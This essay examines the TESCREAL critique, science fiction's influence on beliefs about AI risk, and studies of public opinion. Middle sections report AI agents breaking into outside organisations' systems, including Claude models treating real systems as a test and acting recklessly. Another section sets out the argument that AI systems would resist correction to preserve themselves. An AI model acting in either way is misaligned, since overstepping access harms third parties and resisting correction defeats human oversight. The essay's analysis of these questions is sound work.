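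Torres has given a partly practical reason for the acronym. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a discussion with Gebru, Torres recalls that naming Bostrom meant linking him to several of the movements. Doing this for every person named made the paper unmanageable, and the acronym solved that problem. Torres has also described the disagreement between those who want to speed AI up and those who fear it as a family dispute, because both sides hope for the same future in space.

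This justifies using the acronym to describe who knew whom, but it explains individual motives less well. Many effective altruists donate to malaria prevention and never think about digital minds, and the label does not distinguish them from someone who wants to upload a brain.

The other common objection is that a belief's origins do not show it to be false. Galton also developed correlation and regression, and AI ethics scholars rightly use the statistics that he and other eugenicists founded to measure bias in face recognition. Gebru and Torres reply that the old attitudes persist and still shape what gets built, and they cite evidence such as a racist email that Bostrom sent to an Extropian mailing list in 1996 and apologised for in 2023. If they are right, outsiders have good reason to doubt promises that AGI will benefit everyone. But a few prominent people's statements cannot show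 what thousands of engineers believe, and none of this evidence helps settle whether developers could lose control of a very capable system.

The paper also makes an argument that does not depend on genealogy. Engineers make a product safe by stating what it is for and the conditions in which it must work, then testing it under those conditions. Nobody can do this for a system that is supposed to do anything anywhere, so Gebru and Torres urge researchers to build systems with a well-defined scope. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins qualifies, because biologists can compare its predictions with shapes they have measured. Testers can test a general model on particular tasks, as Epoch did, but they learn little about uses they did not think to test.

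This is in tension with Bender's position. If all AI systems were purpose-built, as she assumes, testing them would be manageable. The worry about untestable systems becomes serious where that assumption fails, so the results of 2026 have strengthened Gebru and Torres's case for caution and weakened Bender's position. Following Gebru and Torres's advice would also now mean giving up more, since a developer who kept strictly to defined tasks would lose the general models that now produce new mathematics.

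### Where fiction enters

Science fiction plays only a small part in the TESCREAL paper, which mainly traces a history of eugenicists, philosophers, mailing lists and donors. Torres's essays for general readers focus more on the posthuman future in space that Gebru and her co-authors had attacked in their reply to the pause letter. That future resembles science fiction, but this does not show that novels inspired it.

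In *We're Sorry We Created the Torment Nexus*, a talk published in 2023, the novelist Charles Stross makes the stronger claim that technology billionaires are trying to build what they read about when young. Elon Musk wants a colony on Mars, Jeff Bezos favours giant habitats in orbit, and Mark Zuckerberg spent billions on a "metaverse", a word from Neal Stephenson's 1992 novel *Snow Crash*. Stross, who has written novels about superhuman AI, borrows the TESCREAL label and adds the literary history that the paper mostly leaves out. He warns that authors like him write to entertain, and that readers should not mistake their stories for plans.

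He is persuasive about where some of these projects got their names and imagery, but his clearest examples concern space travel and virtual worlds. In AI, the commercial motive is hard to separate from the influence of fiction, because a company would want software that could do its employees' work even if nobody there had heard of the Singularity.

### Blaming the builder

Gebru combined the marketing and motivation claims in her interviews of autumn 2026. She told Duran (2026), in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, that the billionaires' talk of utopia and apocalypse contains a coded message that the machine god will save humanity if they control it and destroy humanity if others do. She also recalled asking Musk in 2015 why he did not regard climate change as the existential risk. He replied that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could. The anecdote fits the motivation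 claim better than the marketing one because it suggests that his fear was more than a sales pitch for a finished product.

In the same interview, she said that the companies had amplified such rhetoric before their planned share sales and were now also using it as an excuse not to go ahead with them. Her explanation is hard to test by whether the sales happen, because it fits either outcome.

Her legal argument is stronger. She told Democracy Now! that executives lobby for self-regulation so that nobody can hold them "liable through existing laws". The law can hold a manufacturer liable for a faulty product, but a superintelligence in films answers to no one.

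Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* to the official investigations of OpenAI, whose AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for software developers. They argue that a model's outputs reflect no intent of its own and result from human decisions. They want investigators to begin with what managers knew and decided, because starting with why the model behaved as it did helps the company present an ordinary failure of safeguards as a strange new accident.

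Anthropic's response to its own failures is a useful test of this view. In several cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' real systems after testers told them they were in a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) focuses on the models' conduct. It concludes that they discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but did not try to hide what they did. Nguyen and colleagues would presumably object to starting with the models' conduct.

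Yet the explanation does not clear the company of responsibility. Nine days earlier, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had blamed a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It added that the company had described both faults in earlier reports on its models. A plaintiff's lawyer could cite that statement to show that the company knew about the tendencies before the incidents.

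The explanation also affects what needs to be fixed. A configuration error had connected the models to the internet, but correcting it would not be enough. In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave a Claude model internet access, and it also took unauthorised actions. A regulator who looked only at the network settings would have missed the part of the problem that lies in training.

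Engineers have long assigned blame for failures while also explaining their technical causes. When the Quebec Bridge collapsed during construction in 1907, killing 75 workers, a Canadian royal commission traced the failure to badly designed steel members and blamed errors of judgement by two engineers, whom it named. It also reported that the profession did not yet know enough about how large steel columns behave under load. Studying the steel did not excuse the engineers or imply that the bridge had acted on its own.

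The critics' remaining complaint is that Anthropic wrote both accounts of its own models. A phrase like "alignment issue" draws attention to the software and away from the people who chose to run it without its usual safeguards. The company said it planned to have METR, an outside evaluator, review the incidents. An investigator with the power to demand internal records could go further and ask why the models acted as they did and who decided to run them that way.

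## Replies from AI safety researchers and what the evidence shows

AI safety researchers objected to film robots long before the clash of 2023. They think films make people laugh at a real danger, while AI ethics scholars think films make people take an imaginary one seriously.

### A shared dislike of the Terminator

Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, wrote that more than half the time he raised the subject of advanced AI, people answered by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He argued that people treated these plots as historical precedents, as if the events had happened on another planet and might happen again here. He did not think they believed the films, since nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the day Skynet starts its war.

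Yudkowsky explained the mistake in terms of bits of evidence, each of which doubles the odds that a hypothesis is true. A scenario as detailed as *The Matrix*, where machines keep people in capsules, might start at odds of 1 to $2^{100}$. After 98 bits of evidence the odds are 1 to 4, and a few more bits make it nearly certain. Almost all of that evidence is needed just to justify considering the scenario, and someone who begins by asking whether the future will resemble *The Matrix* has skipped that step. Novelists can't supply this justification for their readers, because a plot has to follow a single future. Yudkowsky admitted that he had once made the error himself, in an argument about brain implants, by insisting that a character in a Vernor Vinge novel had lost most of his hardware before remembering that the character was fictional.

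Bostrom (2002) had already named a "good-story bias" in *Existential Risks*. If films and novels shape people's sense of what is realistic, people will overestimate the probability of dramatic futures and underestimate that of dull ones. For example, few films show humanity dying out suddenly, with no warning and no successor, because that would make a poor story. Bostrom advised moving some probability from the dramatic scenarios to the dull ones, and thought this might raise the estimate of total risk. His advice implies assigning less probability to a long war with robots, which makes an excellent story.

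Films may also have discouraged researchers from studying existential risk from AI. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, asked why technical researchers had written so little about it. One of the four reasons they gave was that the idea first became popular as a science fiction trope, and that sensational press reports then deterred some academics.

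The Future of Life Institute has responded to bad stories about AI by sponsoring contests in which teams invent futures with friendly AI and screenwriters draft television scripts about it. The institute's Emilia Javorsky told Scientific American that people picture a machine with a "Machiavellian soul", although real systems have no malevolence. Even so, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Fortune (2026) returned to James Cameron's old films and asked, "Have we learned nothing since then?"

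Some people who worry about AI think the comparison with science fiction is fair. skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to how the journalist Kelsey Piper mocked plots in which robots develop "a deep loathing for humanity". Skynet has no such loathing. In the first Terminator film it classes all people as a threat, and in the second it fights back when its operators try to pull the plug. Safety researchers use the term instrumental convergence for the idea that a system with almost any goal has reason to stay switched on and to remove whatever might stop it. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, had separated serious hypotheses from film plots because the real danger is indifference, and had classed Skynet as malevolent, but skluug is right about the plot.

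skluug concedes that the time travel is absurd and that people would not get a fair fight against a superintelligence, which would make the real thing "worse than Terminator". The essay also accuses safety advocates of motivated reasoning, because they deny the likeness in order not to sound crazy. The denial is bad tactics too. An advocate who says the danger is nothing like the film, then describes a system that resists being switched off, has handed the critics their point. It would be better to admit the resemblance and argue that it doesn't matter.

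### Whether resemblance to fiction counts against a claim

The case for fearing a loss of control can be stated without any film. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct it in roughly five steps:

1. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want, as King Midas did when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold.
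2. Whatever its final goal, an AI system will probably find it useful to preserve itself, protect that goal and acquire resources.
3. A system that can improve itself may quickly become far more capable than people.
4. When people notice that its goal is wrong and try to correct it, the system will resist.
5. If it already plans and persuades much better than they do, they will fail.

Critics can challenge any of these steps, and the third and fifth are very much open to dispute. But a step's similarity to something in a Cameron film is not a reason to reject it.

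Fiction writers also anticipated the harms that AI ethics scholars study. In the 1953 comic "Judgment Day", robots discriminate against one another by the colour of their casing. In Asimov's "All the Troubles of the World" (1958), a computer predicts crimes, and officials put a man under house arrest for a crime he knows nothing about. Nobody thinks these stories weaken the evidence of biased software or wrongful arrests.

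Critics can reply that they use "science fiction" as shorthand for something nobody has observed. It would be a mistake to expect teleportation soon because it appears in countless stories. Critics can likewise argue that AI takeover is unlikely because it depends on other things that exist only in stories, such as self-replicating nanomachines. This is a respectable argument, but it relies on a lack of evidence, so critics have to recheck it as evidence arrives. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, wrote that the investigators' report on the Hugging Face break-in "reads like science fiction". The report described real events, though nothing close to extinction.

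The safety researchers' reply also has a limit. If people believe in a scenario only because they have seen it so often, they would believe it whether or not it was true, so their belief is weak evidence. Safety advocates like to cite a 2016 survey, quoted by Critch and Krueger, in which machine learning researchers gave a median probability of 5 per cent to an outcome as bad as human extinction. That figure deserves some weight if the respondents relied on technical knowledge, but much less if they relied on a familiar scenario, and the figure alone is not enough to tell which they did.

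The picture can also come from outside Hollywood. One academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) said that books by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark contain "wonderful stories" about AGI. The academic added that these stories make AGI easy to discuss, but that this does not mean it is the greatest risk. Yudkowsky's warning about fictional evidence also applies to his own side's thought experiments.

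Disbelief can be equally poor evidence about the risk, for example when someone rejects it because Arnold Schwarzenegger's one-liners are silly. Films might therefore increase or reduce belief in the risk, and only data can show which.

### How far films shape opinion

*Scary Robots* (2019) reports a survey that Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, who study AI narratives, designed to find out how people judge four hopes and four fears about AI. A market research company ran the survey for the BBC with 1,078 members of an online panel and weighted the answers to represent the UK population.

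| What AI might do | Had heard of it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make people over-reliant and replace them in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 48% |
| Enable computers to become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| Strengthen the military with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 42% |
| Make people prefer AI's company to other people's | 20% | 51% | 18% |
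| Let people live forever | 19% | 21% | 19% |
| Become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 18% |
| Make people more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% |

More people worried about being replaced than about being overpowered. The item about power, which Cave and colleagues call "Uprising", is also mildly worded, so someone could agree with it without imagining robots.

The misinformation claim gets more support from an earlier question, where people were asked to describe AI to a friend. Of the 622 who did so, 42 per cent gave a plausible definition and 25 per cent mentioned robots. Cave and colleagues think films, which usually give AI a body, partly explain the confusion. But only 14 people mentioned fiction, two of them *The Terminator*, and the researchers say this is too few to draw conclusions from. The survey describes what people believed before chatbots became common. It did not compare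 people who watched many films with people who watched few, so it does not show even a correlation between films and beliefs.

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter came closer to testing causation in a 2018 paper that they summarised for Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons. Some respondents read about "killer robots" and others read a neutral term. Half answered questions about which science fiction films they had seen and then gave their views on the weapons, while the other half gave their views first. Neither the label nor the reminder of films had a significant effect on views in the sample as a whole.

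People who had seen many of the films were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they were asked about the films first. The researchers controlled the order of the questions, so being reminded of the films probably did strengthen these viewers' opposition. The link between watching the films and opposing the weapons is only a correlation, because people who already distrust military machines may enjoy stories about them.

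By contrast, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) found in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* that Americans who watched more science fiction were more supportive of AI. The two results are compatible, since a person can like AI and oppose arming it, but they make it hard to maintain that science fiction simply makes people fear AI.

Research published in 2026 has not settled the matter. *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026), an interview study of young adults, still describes the effects of dystopian AI stories as under-researched. It distinguishes what people can imagine from what they expect. A viewer may be able to picture a robot uprising in detail and think it very unlikely, and a survey that measures only whether people have heard of the idea will miss the difference. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations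 in Science Fiction* (2026), a Hungarian review of research published up to 2025, concludes that fiction's influence is complex and depends heavily on context.

Americans' distrust of AI may have little to do with films. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (2025) found that they viewed AI science more negatively than climate science or science in general, and worried most about unintended consequences. Their views did not improve between 2024 and 2025, as more of them began using AI. The study does not establish whether media exposure contributed to these views. Testing the effect of films would require showing a hostile-AI film to a random half of a large sample and questioning everyone again some weeks later.

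### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction claim much more directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in all. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

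Participants in three groups read five headlines with short introductions, which ChatGPT had rewritten from real ones in the style of the New York Times. One group read about existential risk, another about immediate harms and the third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

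The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 points in Study 3. If the distraction claim is correct, the same headlines should also have lowered ratings of immediate harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study and scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
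| Capability | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The adjusted p-values account for the large number of hypotheses, and values below 0.05 are conventionally considered significant. Only one result is significant. In Study 1, people who had read about extinction thought AI *more* capable of immediate harm, which counts against the critics. The result that best supports the critics, a fall in perceived impact in Study 2, narrowly misses significance and did not recur in the larger Study 3. A rough calculation from the reported figures gives a 95 per cent interval of about −0.2 to +0.4 for Study 3, so a fall as large as the one in Study 2 looks unlikely, though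 a small one remains possible.

Participants in Study 3 also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about the effects of months of coverage, because participants answered soon after a single brief exposure.

The larger problem is that participants can rate every danger a ten, while newspapers, foundations and legislative committees have limited space, money and time. Extinction could crowd discrimination out of news coverage, funding and hearings even if every voter remained just as worried about discrimination. Hoes and Gilardi did ask for rankings in the first two studies, which force people to choose, but they tested the distraction claim on the ratings.

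As Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument, critics say that talk of existential risk attracts investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future and leads politicians to legislate for hypothetical systems. The philosophers doubt most of these claims. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion in 2023, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the money and the alarm. They point out that in 2024 Gavin Newsom, California's governor, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed the bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. They also cite search data and continued funding for AI ethics organisations as signs that interest in present harms had held steady or grown.

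They conclude that the distraction claim is "largely unsupported", which seems right for the evidence they had, all of it from 2024 or earlier. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, so he has a side in the dispute. Steady interest in AI ethics also does not rule out displacement, since that interest might otherwise have grown faster. The philosophers accept that some trade-offs are real, since removing bias from training data may do nothing to prevent a loss of control.

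Phillips (2026), an opponent of the critics, gives them a better example. *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, an article for Jacobin that Portside reposted, observes that the UK's AI Security Institute has shifted from evaluating ethical concerns to cyberwarfare and catastrophic risks. Phillips offers this as proof that serious people are worried. Because the institute has a limited staff, the shift is also consistent with the critics' claim that attention to catastrophic risks displaces work on ethics. To blame talk of extinction, though, a critic would have to show that it led ministers to change the institute's priorities, and that they weren't responding to hacking becoming a more urgent problem.

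### Whom alarm serves

The scholar Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps the people who sell it. By September 2026, the left was split over whether warnings of AI catastrophe were criti-hype. Richard Seymour called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" in a post on X, while Phillips argued in Jacobin that people should take it seriously.

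Phillips concedes that the public has heard many false alarms, from the millennium bug to the fear that a particle collider would create a black hole and swallow the Earth, but points out that there is a wolf in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. Phillips also argues that many of the people now raising the alarm have nothing to sell, such as Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who has warned of risks to banking infrastructure. This example answers the charge that every warning is marketing, but it does little to support the claim about extinction, because Bailey was not warning about that.

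The people who do predict extinction are often closer to the industry. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that month, wrote that the people building AI sincerely fear it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 per cent. Coxon's resignation is hard to reconcile with Seymour's claim that the whole thing is a public relations game. But a sincere employee can still be useful to a company that wants investors to think its product is powerful, so Coxon and Hubinger refute only the part of the charge about motive.

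Swoboda and colleagues doubt that spreading alarm would be a clever strategy for a company. They point out that tobacco and energy firms played down the dangers of their products, and that frightened voters tend to demand regulation. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a dangerous ability in an AI model, such as hacking into a bank, also shows that the model is capable, while the harm cigarettes do doesn't make them a better product. Their other example is stronger. In 2024 whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting safety risks to the authorities. A company that wanted alarm for its own sake would have little reason to do that.

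The laws proposed by politicians who are alarmed about AI offer a more practical test. Futrelle's article in The Nation urges readers to be afraid and regulate aggressively. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced that month that they planned a bill to permanently ban the development of superintelligent AI. According to Phillips, the bill would also pause advanced AI research until the United States had a strict new safety regime, and direct the government to seek treaties like those on nuclear and biological weapons.

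It is hard to see how OpenAI or Anthropic would gain from a permanent ban on the technology that, by Coxon's account, they are racing to build. A company might much more easily gain from licensing rules that only rich firms could afford to follow, and a temporary pause could help today's leaders by keeping rivals from catching up. Executives may also enjoy the publicity from a bill they expect to fail.
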